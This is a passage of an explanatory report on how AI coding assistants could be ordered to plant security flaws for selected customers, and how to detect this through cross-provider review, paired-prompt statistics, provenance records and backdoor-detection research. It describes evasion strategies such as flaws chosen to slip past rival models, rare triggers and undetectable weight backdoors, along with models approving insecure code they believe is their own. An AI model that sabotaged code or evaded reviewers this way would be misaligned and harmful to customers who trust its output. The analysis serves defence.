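CodeRabbit also found none of seven flaws that a reviewer could confirm only by reading files the change hadn't touched. The contractor's login page could easily be such a case, because the best evidence that the page should check who clicked the link might be another page in the same project that does check.

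Contractors sometimes deliver only a compiled program, which consists of instructions for the processor and is much harder to review than source code. Quesma's *We hid backdoors in ~40MB binaries* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents looked for backdoors in such programs. In February the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49% of the time. A later ranking in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* puts Opus 4.6 second.

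### Giving the code to a rival's model

A model is a poor judge of its own work. According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated code changes as less risky, and approved insecure changes more often, when they believed they had written them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models used as judges tended to overrate weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company.

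Self-review still catches many accidental flaws. The models that Blain and Noiseux tested recognised 70 of 89 proven flaws in their own code when asked to review it. But it offers little protection against a government order, because a provider ordered to leave out the check can also make its reviewer ignore the omission.

Having another company's model review the code helps only if that company isn't under the same order. The American government could give the same order to Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ministry worried about American sabotage would get more protection by having a French or Chinese model review Claude's code. If the ministry is worried about Chinese sabotage, it could have Claude review Qwen's code. To get a known flaw past both models, two governments would have to cooperate, or one would have to infiltrate a foreign company.

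The reviewing company sees the whole program, including any accidental flaws that its government might want to know about, and a dishonest company could leave them out of its review. A ministry could avoid sending its code to a second foreign company by running an open-weight reviewer on its own machines. It should also let the reviewer comment on the code but not edit it, since a reviewer that can edit could add flaws.

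A sabotaging provider could also test each planted flaw on rivals' models, most of which are sold publicly, and deliver only the flaws those models miss. The models would catch flaws chosen this way less often than their average catch rates imply.

### What compilers teach about comparing independent systems

Programmers have long looked for errors in compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, by comparing independent compilers. William McKeeman of the Digital Equipment Corporation described this method, called differential testing, in 1998. A tester compiles the same program with several compilers, runs each version and investigates any differences in the results. The tester doesn't need to know the right result beforehand. In 2011, University of Utah researchers reported that they had found more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs in three years using Csmith,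 their tool for writing random test programs. They had never seen a majority of compilers agree on a wrong result.

A compiler can also insert malicious code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in his Turing Award lecture, published in 1984. A compromised compiler could detect when it was compiling the Unix login program and add a backdoor. It could also detect when it was compiling its own source code and add the same behaviour to each new version of itself. Nobody could find the backdoor by reading the source code of either program.

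David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, developed an answer in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. To test a suspect compiler, A, the user has an unrelated compiler, T, translate A's published source code, S, into a new compiler, B. B contains different instructions from A, because T translated it, but it should do exactly the same job. The user then has A and B each translate S. If A does only what S specifies, both do the same job on the same text, so the two resulting files match bit for bit. If A secretly adds something to new versions of itself, the files differ.

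The method allows compiler T to have bugs, or even a backdoor, as long as it doesn't share them with A. But the files can match only if a compiler always turns the same source code into exactly the same file, which reproducible builds also require.

Wheeler's method can't be applied to a coding assistant, because a model has no short, readable source code from which another company's system could rebuild it, and the same model may produce a different program each time it gets the same request.

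### Comparing programs that share no lines

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar programs are when models write them for the same task. On a scale where 1 means identical, C++ programs from different models averaged 0.55 and programs from the same model averaged 0.76. A tester who treated every textual difference as suspicious would flag every program. For example, one assistant may store password-reset codes in a database while another puts a digital signature in the reset link, and both can be correct.

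The tester therefore has to compare what the programs do. Suppose the contractor asks four assistants to write the password-reset page and specifies the web addresses and data formats in advance, so that the same tests run on all four versions. One test requests a link for Alice's account and tries to use it to change Bob's password. Others use a link twice, or a week late. If three versions reject one of these attempts and the fourth accepts it, somebody reads the fourth version's code. Tests of normal use won't help, because the flawed page works correctly for honest visitors.

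Comparing the four programs is most useful for finding missing security checks that nobody thought to test for. Someone who thinks of the Alice and Bob test can run it on a single program and doesn't need the other three. For other checks, a model could list every security check in each program, and a person could then look into any that appear in some lists but not in others. This would reveal a missing check even if the contractor had never heard of that kind of flaw.

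Many of these differences will be harmless. For example, one program may use a standard library for a task that another handles in its own code. Paying for four versions of everything would also cancel much of the saving from using an assistant, so the method makes most sense for the few parts of a program where a flaw would do the most damage, such as logins, payments and encryption.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

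These checks work better if independent systems fail in different ways. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 by having students at two American universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification, then running a million tests on each. The individual versions were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 tests, far more than chance would predict. Nogueira and colleagues list causes found in later research, including programmers reading an ambiguous specification the same way and having similar design habits.

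Programs written by different models also tend to fail the same tests. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. If one program fails six of 30 tests and another fails five, they should share about one failure (6 × 5 ÷ 30) if their failures are unrelated. In about 66% of pairs, the overlap was significantly larger than this calculation predicts. The figure rose to 72% for edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where many security flaws occur.

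Part of the overlap occurs because some tests are harder than others, but a customer is unprotected whenever both programs fail, whatever the reason. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability only from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, that share fell to 24%.

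AI reviewers also tend to miss the same flaws. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the three best models found 78.1%, 76.2% and 74.7% of the flaws. If their misses had been unrelated, the three together would have found about 98.7%, but they found 89.8%. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws, when fewer than one would be expected if their misses were unrelated. More than half of the 23 were logic errors, the broad category that a missing ownership check usually falls into. Some of the shared misses may be grading errors, since one model judged all the answers.

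It is unclear whether better models will make more independent errors. Kim and colleagues examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. Nogueira and colleagues found nearly the opposite for code, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The studies' tasks and measures differ too much to settle the question.

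Models sold under different brands can also share an origin. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Anysphere built Cursor's Composer 2 on a Moonshot AI model, so a contractor who compared those two would be making a much weaker comparison than the brand names suggest.

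Shared errors are a strong reason not to settle disagreements by vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested legal questions rather than code, and found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. If only one assistant in four includes a check, the contractor should still find out why it did.

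Mistakes that assistants share by accident are less of a problem for detecting sabotage than these figures suggest. If a government orders one provider to introduce a flaw, there is no particular reason to expect the same flaw in its rivals' code, so a comparison would reveal it. But a careful saboteur would leave out a check that other assistants often omit too. The flawed program would then look like most of the others, and a human reviewer could take the omission for an ordinary mistake.

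### Auditing a provider without a right answer

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) presents a statistical test of whether one model's answers differ from those of a group of other models by more than chance would explain. The test is meant to detect rules that a company has built into its own model, such as topics it avoids, for which no neutral correct answer exists.

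They put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to eight systems. One of their measures converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and calculates how far it is from the other systems' answers. For the other, a judge model scores each answer on a scale that runs from factual to openly censored. If sᵢ is the score of the system under test on question i, its deviation on that question is

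dᵢ = sᵢ − (the median of the other systems' scores),

and its overall score is the median of all the dᵢ.

DeepSeek-R1 deviated significantly on DeepSeek's own service but not on Amazon's servers. The two copies behaved almost identically on 100 questions about American politics. On questions about Meta, Meta's chatbot differed in the same way from Llama 4, the openly available model behind it.

DeepSeek's service therefore seems to change the answers, perhaps through a filter, a hidden instruction or a different version of the weights. But the published weights had political training too, since CrowdStrike found refusals built into them. Most of the comparison systems were Western, and different answers might have looked unusual if most had been Chinese.

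Arbabi and Kerschbaum tested answers rather than code, but their method could be adapted by sending the same programming tasks to two hosts of one model and counting missing security checks instead of scoring censorship. The tester would still have to choose the subject in advance, so the method could only confirm an existing suspicion. The median deviation would also miss rare changes. If a provider weakened 10% of its answers and left the rest normal, the median would normally stay at zero, while the other measure, which uses an average, would change slightly.

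### How many responses a paired-prompt test needs

A paired-prompt test avoids some of these problems by comparing the same model's answers to two versions of a prompt. But a model's answers vary so much between attempts that a tester can learn almost nothing from a single pair. Booz Allen warns that most companies' acceptance tests run each version only once.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether mentioning a certain customer raises the share of vulnerable programs from 19% to 27.2%, the figures from CrowdStrike's Tibet example. The tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of responses needed for each version of the prompt is

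n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.19, p₂ is 0.272 and p is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The answer is about 414 responses with the customer's name and 414 without it. CrowdStrike had 250 for each description, which would detect a rise of this size only about 59% of the time.

Testing 120 possible triggers requires more responses per prompt, because each trigger adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the tester can divide the 5% by 120, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to about 3.53. Each version of the prompt then needs about 1,000 responses. Testing 120 triggers and a neutral prompt therefore takes about 121,000 responses, four times as many as CrowdStrike collected from each model.

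Smaller effects take far more responses to detect. If the sabotage raised the share of vulnerable programs only from 19% to 21%, the tester would need about 6,300 responses per version even for a single trigger. Counting one serious flaw that rarely happens by accident reduces the number needed. Detecting the same rise of 8.2 percentage points from a starting rate of 3% takes only about 153 responses per version. But the tester must pick the flaw before seeing the results, to avoid choosing one that differs between versions only by chance.

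The calculation also treats every response as independent. Many runs of one task reveal little about other tasks, so adding tasks is better than repeating the same few. The two prompts should also differ only in the customer's identity. For part of its study, Booz Allen used longer descriptions that paired an engineer at a Chinese state-owned telecoms company with one at an American telecoms company, each working under national security standards. Both descriptions asked for secure code. Booz Allen's description of a neutral engineer didn't mention security, so a comparison with it would have partly measured the effect of asking for secure code.

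All of these numbers apply only if the tester has guessed the trigger. If one prompt in a million contains it, a tester who tries N random prompts will miss it every time with probability (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about three million prompts. The tester would then probably have only a few triggered answers, mixed in with roughly 570,000 that would be vulnerable without any sabotage, at the 19% rate.

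The contractor is in a much better position because it already has its own account, files and project names. It can send tasks from its normal account and send the same tasks, with identifying names removed, from an account the provider can't link to it. This replaces a search through millions of prompts with a comparison of several hundred. The provider might notice hundreds of repeated requests and switch the sabotage off, so the contractor should use realistic tasks and spread them over weeks. If the provider updates its model during that time, the contractor has to check that both accounts used the same version.

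### Which sabotage these checks would catch

| Sabotage | Review of the code | Comparing providers | Paired-prompt test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same flaw in most customers' code | Good chance, because many people review it | Good chance | No chance, because both prompts produce the flaw |
| Frequent flaws for one customer | Good chance if that customer reviews carefully | Good chance from the customer's own account | Good chance from the customer's own account |
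| One flaw, once, for one customer | Depends on a single review | Only if the customer compares that very task | Almost no chance |

Broad, frequent sabotage is therefore a poor choice for a government that wants to keep it secret. If AI reviewers let through only 3% of planted flaws, as in *CyberDual* when an attack had to get past several reviews, a saboteur would have to plant 76 flaws for a 90% chance of getting at least one into the ministry's system. The contractor would find about 74 of them. With a 20% survival rate, 11 flaws would be enough. Good review strengthens the sceptics' argument that sabotage isn't worth the risk, provided the saboteur can't tell beforehand which flaws will survive.

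A provider that rehearses against a customer's reviewers can tell, at least roughly, which flaws they will miss. It could wait for a task where a missing check is easy to overlook, plant one flaw that rival models fail to notice, and then do nothing unusual for a year. Statistical tests would have almost nothing to detect, and the outcome would depend on whoever reviewed that one change. A ministry that fears this sort of attack should have its contractor send every change to logins, permissions and encryption through several reviewers, including some that the provider can't rehearse against, such as a specialist with a private set of hostile tests.

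## What records of a code's origin can and cannot show

Suppose a newspaper reveals that an assistant wrote flawed code for selected customers for six weeks last spring. The ministry would want to review everything the assistant wrote for it in those weeks, but could do so only if somebody had recorded which code that was. Software companies have good systems for recording how a finished program was built, but far weaker ones for recording which model wrote the source code.

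### From a fingerprint to a check before use

A provenance record starts with a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of a file. The usual formula, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 binary digits. Changing one character of the file changes about half of those digits. Nobody has found two files with the same fingerprint, so a claim about a fingerprint applies to one exact file.

The computer that builds the program then writes a statement of how it did so. A framework called in-toto provides a common format for the statement, which includes the file's fingerprint, the type of claim and the claim itself. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is an industry specification that requires the claim to include who built the file, by what process and from what inputs. DevGuard's *Provenance Tracking* describes an everyday use. An operator can check the provenance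 record to find out whether a build came before or after yesterday's repair, which a label such as "v1.2" doesn't show.

SLSA grades builds by how hard it is to forge the record of their origin. At level 1 a record exists, but anyone could fake it. At level 2 a hosted build service signs the record, so a file changed afterwards no longer matches it. Level 3 also prevents the project's own build steps from accessing the signing key, which protects against an employee or intruder who tampers with the build while it runs. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added separate levels for how people write, review and manage source code (SLSA, 2025).

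Signing normally requires a secret key, which can be lost or stolen. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The developer or build service logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the account to a new key for about ten minutes. The program cosign signs the statement, discards the key and enters the signature in Sigstore's public log, Rekor. Anyone can later confirm that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

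The log combines the fingerprints of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. Proving that a log of a billion entries contains a particular entry takes only about 30 fingerprints, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. If the log's operator secretly altered an old entry, the overall fingerprint would no longer match the copies outsiders had kept.

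Finally, the ministry's computer checks the record before it installs the program. It calculates the fingerprint of the file it received, verifies the signature, and compares the builder and the source with the ones the ministry expects. Many programs still come without a signed record. The Python Package Index, the main public library of Python code, reported that 17% of uploads in 2025 included one.

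A public log could also protect the part of a coding assistant that runs on the user's machine. Hushmail's chief technology officer said that the company's server could send one customer an altered encryption program. If customers' computers accepted only files listed in a public log, the altered program would have to appear there, and outsiders could ask why it existed. This works because every customer is supposed to receive the same program, so it doesn't work for generated code, which differs between customers.

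### Ingredient lists for software and models

A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions, usually in the standard SPDX or CycloneDX format. SLSA compares it to the ingredient label on food, and its own rules to the hygiene and sealing standards that make the label believable. When someone finds a flaw in a library, an operator can search these lists for programs that use it instead of inspecting every program.

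Both formats now cover machine-learning models, CycloneDX since 2023 and SPDX since 2024, so a list can name a model, the model it was based on and its training data. But these lists describe the models inside a product. The contractor's login page contains no model, so its list could be complete and correct without mentioning the assistant that wrote the page. The AI bill of materials that the House committees propose would have the same gap unless Congress extended it to development tools.

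Developers can also sign the model itself. The Open Source Security Foundation published version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool fingerprints every file of a model and signs the list, so a check would reveal a change to even one weight after publication. The signature would still be valid if the developer had trained in a backdoor before signing. Customers of a hosted model never receive the files, so they can't check the signature without separate proof of what the server runs.

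### Recording which lines an AI wrote

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April 2025 that AI had written 20–30% of the code in some of the company's projects. Sandelin points out that nobody can verify this figure, because there is no reliable way to measure AI's share afterwards. He argues that the tool has to record its own work as it generates the code.

Most programmers store their code in Git, which keeps every recorded change, or commit. Its "blame" command shows who last changed each line but not whether that was a person, an AI or both, as the software consultancy Thoughtworks notes in *Agent Trace* (2026). Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from January, would add this information. Each record gives a file, a range of lines, and whether a human, an AI or both produced them. It can also name the model and link to the conversation that led to the code.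 In April, Thoughtworks reported early interest in the format and advised companies to assess it.

Agent Trace would be more useful to an honest team than to a fraud investigation. The format has no field for a signature. Naming the model is optional, and the tool itself supplies the name. The fingerprints in Cursor's examples have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an ordinary computer could quickly find different code with the same fingerprint. Cursor also doesn't specify where tools should store the records or how to handle them when programmers reorganise a project's history, which gives commits new identifiers.

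Other tools fill some of these gaps. Git AI tracks code from a dozen coding agents line by line, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. agentdiff records the agent, the model, part of the prompt and the exact lines, then signs the record. The signature can show that nobody changed the record later, but not that the model's name was correct. A tool on the programmer's computer also can't record instructions that the provider adds on its server, which is where sabotage of a single account would be easiest.

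### Linux adopts a disclosure rule and drops it

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, tried the simplest kind of record. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) describes a rule, introduced with Linux 7.0, that required anyone who used AI to write a change to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and the model version.

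In July, Brauner (2026) had the names removed, so that the tag read only "LLM" (large language model). He argued that naming products gave their makers free advertising and provided little useful information. Carvalho Chehab (2026) quotes a message in which Theodore Tso, another kernel developer, opposed mandatory names because some contributors use unreleased models whose names aren't public. But investigators would need the name and version if one model came under suspicion. During the debate in 2025, the Linux news site LWN reported that developers expected tags to help them track down every patch made with a particular tool.

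Layton wanted to abolish the tag because many people ignored it and nobody had clearly explained what the information was for. Finding code written by a compromised model would be a good use for it, but missing tags would limit the search. Someone replying on the kernel mailing list counted 706 tagged commits in an early version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. By Linux 7.3 the share had reached about 10% of 18,533 commits, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), though developers believed actual use was much higher. If AI had helped with 40% of those commits, to take a hypothetical figure, the tags would have marked only a quarter of the AI-assisted ones. Vlastimil Babka, whom Stoakes (2026) quotes, thought the rule unenforceable because contributors could deny having used AI.

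Linux kernel maintainers decided in October to drop the AI tag requirement, according to Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026). By early November, the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer mentioned the tag. A human must still review AI-generated code, sign off on it and take full responsibility. Maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, but contributors should explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, instead of in the permanent changelog, according to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). The kernel's mailing lists are public, so the information will survive, but it will be much harder to match to a line of code years later.

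Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks that developers should understand their code and that their choice of tools doesn't matter. That standard is sensible for accepting a patch but less useful once a model is suspected, because a developer can understand every line of a function and still not notice that a check is missing.

### Where one function loses its record

The record of the password-reset function's origin could be lost within minutes of the function's creation. If the contractor's programmer asks the model for it on a web page and pastes the answer into an editor, a tool that monitors coding agents will probably label the code as human-written. If an agent writes the function directly into the project, the tool can attribute it correctly, but if the programmer then renames some variables and rewrites two lines, the record might describe the function as mixed human and AI work.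 The missing check has no line to attribute, so investigators would have to examine every function the model wrote or changed.

A month later, a colleague copies the function into a library that several of the contractor's products share, and Git lists the colleague as the function's author. Before a release, another programmer rewrites the project's commit history to tidy it up. Any Agent Trace record that pointed to the old commits no longer matches a commit in the published project.

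The build service then correctly compiles the library, records the exact source and signs the result. SLSA treats source code that people wrote or reviewed as the start of the supply chain and doesn't trace it further back. The signed record therefore begins with a commit in the colleague's name, after the assistant has finished.

The ministry may instead buy a larger supplier's system that includes the contractor's library. It might then receive a bill of materials that gives the library's name and version. SLSA's levels apply to one product at a time, so the supplier's system can reach level 3 even if the library has no record of its origin. To find out which assistant the contractor's programmers used, the ministry would have to ask the supplier, who would have to ask the contractor, and the programmers may no longer remember.

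### Coding models with an undisclosed base

A programmer who records the assistant's name may still not know which company trained the underlying model. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was based on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 only after users pressed it. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest.

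*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi's published weights. Cursor has described its training method in a paper but has not disclosed the additional training data.

Cognition, another American company, released the coding model SWE-1.5 in October 2025. The company said it had built SWE-1.5 on a leading open-source model but didn't say which one. Outside developers suspected it was one from the Chinese company Zhipu.

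Companies have ordinary commercial reasons not to disclose a base model, and neither case is evidence of sabotage. But undisclosed base models make records much less useful. An Agent Trace record could accurately list Cursor's Composer 2 as the model that wrote a function, and a ministry that searched its records for Kimi would not find that function. A ministry that banned Moonshot's models could just as easily use one without knowing it.

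### A valid signature on sabotaged code

A valid signature shows who made a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. If the assistant's provider signed every function it generated, a provider acting under a government order would sign the flawed login page the same way. SLSA states that it "does not address organizations that intentionally produce malicious software".

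Attackers have already distributed malicious code with genuine signatures. The XZ Utils attacker had become one of the project's maintainers and signed the backdoored releases with a key that users had reason to trust. In 2020, intruders at the American software company SolarWinds inserted malicious code during the build, and the company signed the update and sent it to about 18,000 customers. Level 3 build rules would have made the SolarWinds attack harder, but they would do little against a provider that wrote a flaw deliberately.

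Signatures could still make sabotage riskier for a provider. Each answer could come with a signed receipt containing fingerprints of the weights, the complete input (including the provider's hidden instructions) and the generated code, though no large provider seems to offer this. A provider under orders could put false fingerprints in the receipt, but the contractor would then have signed proof of what the provider had claimed. An auditor or whistleblower with access to the server's logs could check the receipt against them. Receipts would also help to clear an honest provider if an outsider had planted text in the contractor's files, as long as the contractor had kept them.

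### Why nobody can rebuild generated code

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same inputs gets exactly the same file. Several organisations can then build a program separately and compare the files' fingerprints. A match means no single build computer added anything, unless all of them had the same weakness. Volunteers for Debian, a widely used version of Linux, can reproduce well over 90% of its packages in tests. The method can't detect a flaw in the source code, because every build would include it.

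Repeating the assistant's work in the same way, from the prompt to the function, would be useful. But models usually choose each piece of code partly at random, and the provider may have changed the model or its hidden instructions since the first request. Even with the randomness turned off, the answers can vary. Computers round off after each step of a sum, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly different result from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), and a server may group its sums differently depending on how many other requests it is handling. A tiny difference can change which word the model chooses, and everything after that word may then change too.

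In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one request to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that other requests no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 answers were identical. A customer who controls the weights, software and hardware could therefore make generation repeatable, but a customer of a hosted assistant depends on the provider for all three.

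In practice, teams save the generated code and treat it as source. They can then build it reproducibly, which protects it against later tampering but doesn't explain its origin.

### Finding the code again after a warning

Records are most valuable once someone has a reason to suspect a particular model. In a hypothetical case, the contractor maintains two million lines of code, and the suspect model wrote 60,000 of them. At 300 lines an hour, one reviewer would need nearly four working years to read everything but about five weeks to read the suspect part. Reducing the work this much explains why Sandelin wants suppliers to keep even imperfect records.

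How far reviewers can use these records to save time depends on how complete the records are. If they covered only half of the model's work, reviewers who relied on them would finish in half the time but miss every flaw in the other half. The records also need the date and time the code was generated, because a hosted model can change while keeping the same name.

Records could help expose sabotage as well as clean up after it. Customers who kept them could pool the vulnerabilities they found and see whether one kind of flaw kept appearing in one provider's code for one kind of customer. A single contractor who found a missing check would most likely put it down to bad luck. Few companies would want to share a list of their own security flaws, though, so a government agency or industry body they trusted would probably have to collect the lists.

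### What the law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring such records. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to draw up a software bill of materials that covers at least a product's top-level components (those it uses directly). They needn't publish it, but authorities can demand it. The Act doesn't require manufacturers to record which code an AI wrote. It also excludes products made exclusively for defence or national security, as well as most ordinary websites, so the ministry's login page might well fall outside it.

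One part of the Act has applied since 11 September 2026. It requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Before the Act passed, dozens of security experts objected that governments could misuse such reports for spying. The same worry applies more strongly to China's two-day reporting rule, because it covers flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

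Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build the models into their own AI systems, though many open-source models are exempt. The Act gives no such right to a contractor that only uses a finished assistant. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a rule that had required federal software suppliers to attest to secure development practices, and left each agency to decide what to ask for.

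Booz Allen recommends that operators of critical infrastructure work with their suppliers to establish "end-to-end software provenance". For AI-written code, the ministry would have to write this into its contracts. It could require the contractor to record the assistant, the model version and the time whenever an AI writes code for logins, permissions or encryption, and to demand the same of subcontractors. However, the contractor could name the underlying model only if the assistant's provider disclosed it.

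## What open weights let users verify

A contractor that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can tell which model wrote a function without asking a provider, because it has the model file. If the file's fingerprint matches the one the developer published, the contractor has the same weights as everyone else who downloaded that version. Nobody can change them overnight or send the contractor a special copy, so a trigger would have to be in the weights, where every other user could look for it too.

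The contractor must also trust the software that loads the model. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a tampered model file can run malicious code as soon as someone opens it. Existing scanners look for this kind of ordinary malware, but hidden behaviour in the weights is much harder to find.

### Tests that need a copy of the weights

Nobody else sees the tests a contractor runs on its own copy of a model. These tests can also be more precise, because the contractor can read all the probabilities the model calculates for the next piece of code, while hosted services usually reveal few or none of them.

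For example, the contractor could stop the model halfway through the password-reset function, where the ownership check belongs, and compare how likely the model is to write the check next when the file names the ministry and when it names a restaurant. Two calculations could reveal a difference that would take hundreds of finished programs to measure without the weights. Because the model could write the check in many ways and in several places, the contractor would still have to generate whole programs to confirm the result.

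The contractor can also read all of the model's written reasoning, as CrowdStrike did when it studied DeepSeek's refusals. This reasoning may become less informative as models get better at solving problems without writing it out. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anyone with the weights can also examine the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Researchers can record this activity, search it for patterns and switch individual patterns off.

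### What the weights don't show

Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code, because training spreads each behavior across many weights that also affect unrelated behaviors.

The training data might reveal a backdoor more directly than the weights, but few developers publish their data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes the data for its OLMo models. Even with the data, an auditor might have to find 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions.

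Copying the weights also copies any backdoor in them, so companies that compress a model, rename it or build a product on it can pass the backdoor on without knowing.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a search of the weights can miss a backdoor in some simple models, however careful the search is. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it tell any customer how to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

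Their definition of "undetectable" compares an honest training procedure with one that adds a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T, the difference

|Pr[T(honest model) = 1] − Pr[T(backdoored model) = 1]|

is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time stays manageable as the model grows, and a negligible difference is too small for anyone to use. A tester who receives one of the two models therefore can't guess which it is noticeably better than by tossing a coin. In the "black-box" version of the definition, the tester may only send inputs and read the answers. In the "white-box" version, the tester has every weight.

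The black-box proof applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and assumes only that digital signatures are secure. The backdoor acts when an input contains a valid signature, which nobody can produce without the key, so testers can't find any input on which the altered model and the original disagree. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who can examine the weights.

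The white-box proofs cover far fewer models. One applies to a method called random Fourier features, the other to random networks with a single hidden layer. In both, the trainer draws many of the model's numbers at random, and a dishonest trainer rigs the draw. Users couldn't detect the rigging even with the complete training data. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems, such as recovering a hidden direction from noisy measurements or finding a faint pattern in a large table of random numbers.

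The proofs show that a dishonest trainer could build a backdoor into a model, but none of this shows that anyone has done so in a released one. Shumow and Ferguson likewise showed that the number d existed, but not that the NSA had it.

The white-box proofs also don't cover the models behind coding assistants. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proofs depend on knowing the random distribution that honest weights come from, and nobody can write one down for a fully trained model. Other cryptographers have extended the result to language models, but only with a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, which is far too slow to use.

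*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) brings the theory closer to practical models by proving a similar result for networks with many layers. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the tester much. The proof requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. If the first layer turns n inputs into m outputs, the detectable difference is roughly proportional to √(m/n), so the backdoor is harder to detect when that layer compresses its input more. The backdoor's key lets its owner find very different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output. That could fool an image-recognition system, but it isn't a way to make a language model leave out a security check.

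Unlike the sabotage in the login example, these backdoors also require somebody with the key to alter the input, so a government would have to get specially prepared text into the contractor's files. If the trigger were the contractor's name, the contractor would supply it with every request and could notice the effect by removing the name.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result about backdoors that a model learns only from labelled examples. If training can teach a model when to misbehave, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule through the same training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof.

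The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which the weights alone don't provide. A provider under orders could also avoid the result by setting weights directly. Kaneko's method would be most useful after an incident. Contractors that had found flawed functions and kept the requests that produced them might be able to work out which other customers the backdoor targeted.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

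Someone might be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs.

Suppose a program gets a random 15% of addition and subtraction questions wrong, and a user wants to know 20 + 22. The user picks a random number, say 7, and asks for 20 + 7 and 22 − 7. The program answers 27 and 15, and the user asks it to add those. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so if the user does this 101 times with a new random number each time, the majority answer is wrong about 1% of the time. A saboteur who had corrupted the answer to 20 + 22 would gain nothing, because the user hardly ever asks that question directly.

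The method needs no access to weights, so it would also work on hosted models. But the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues covers only tasks with a suitable mathematical structure, such as those whose correct answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Nobody knows how to break a request like "write a password-reset page" into random requests whose answers combine into the page.

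### Recovering triggers from the weights

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers without knowing what they are or what they make the model do. It relies on the fact that backdoored models often memorise the examples used to train the backdoor into them.

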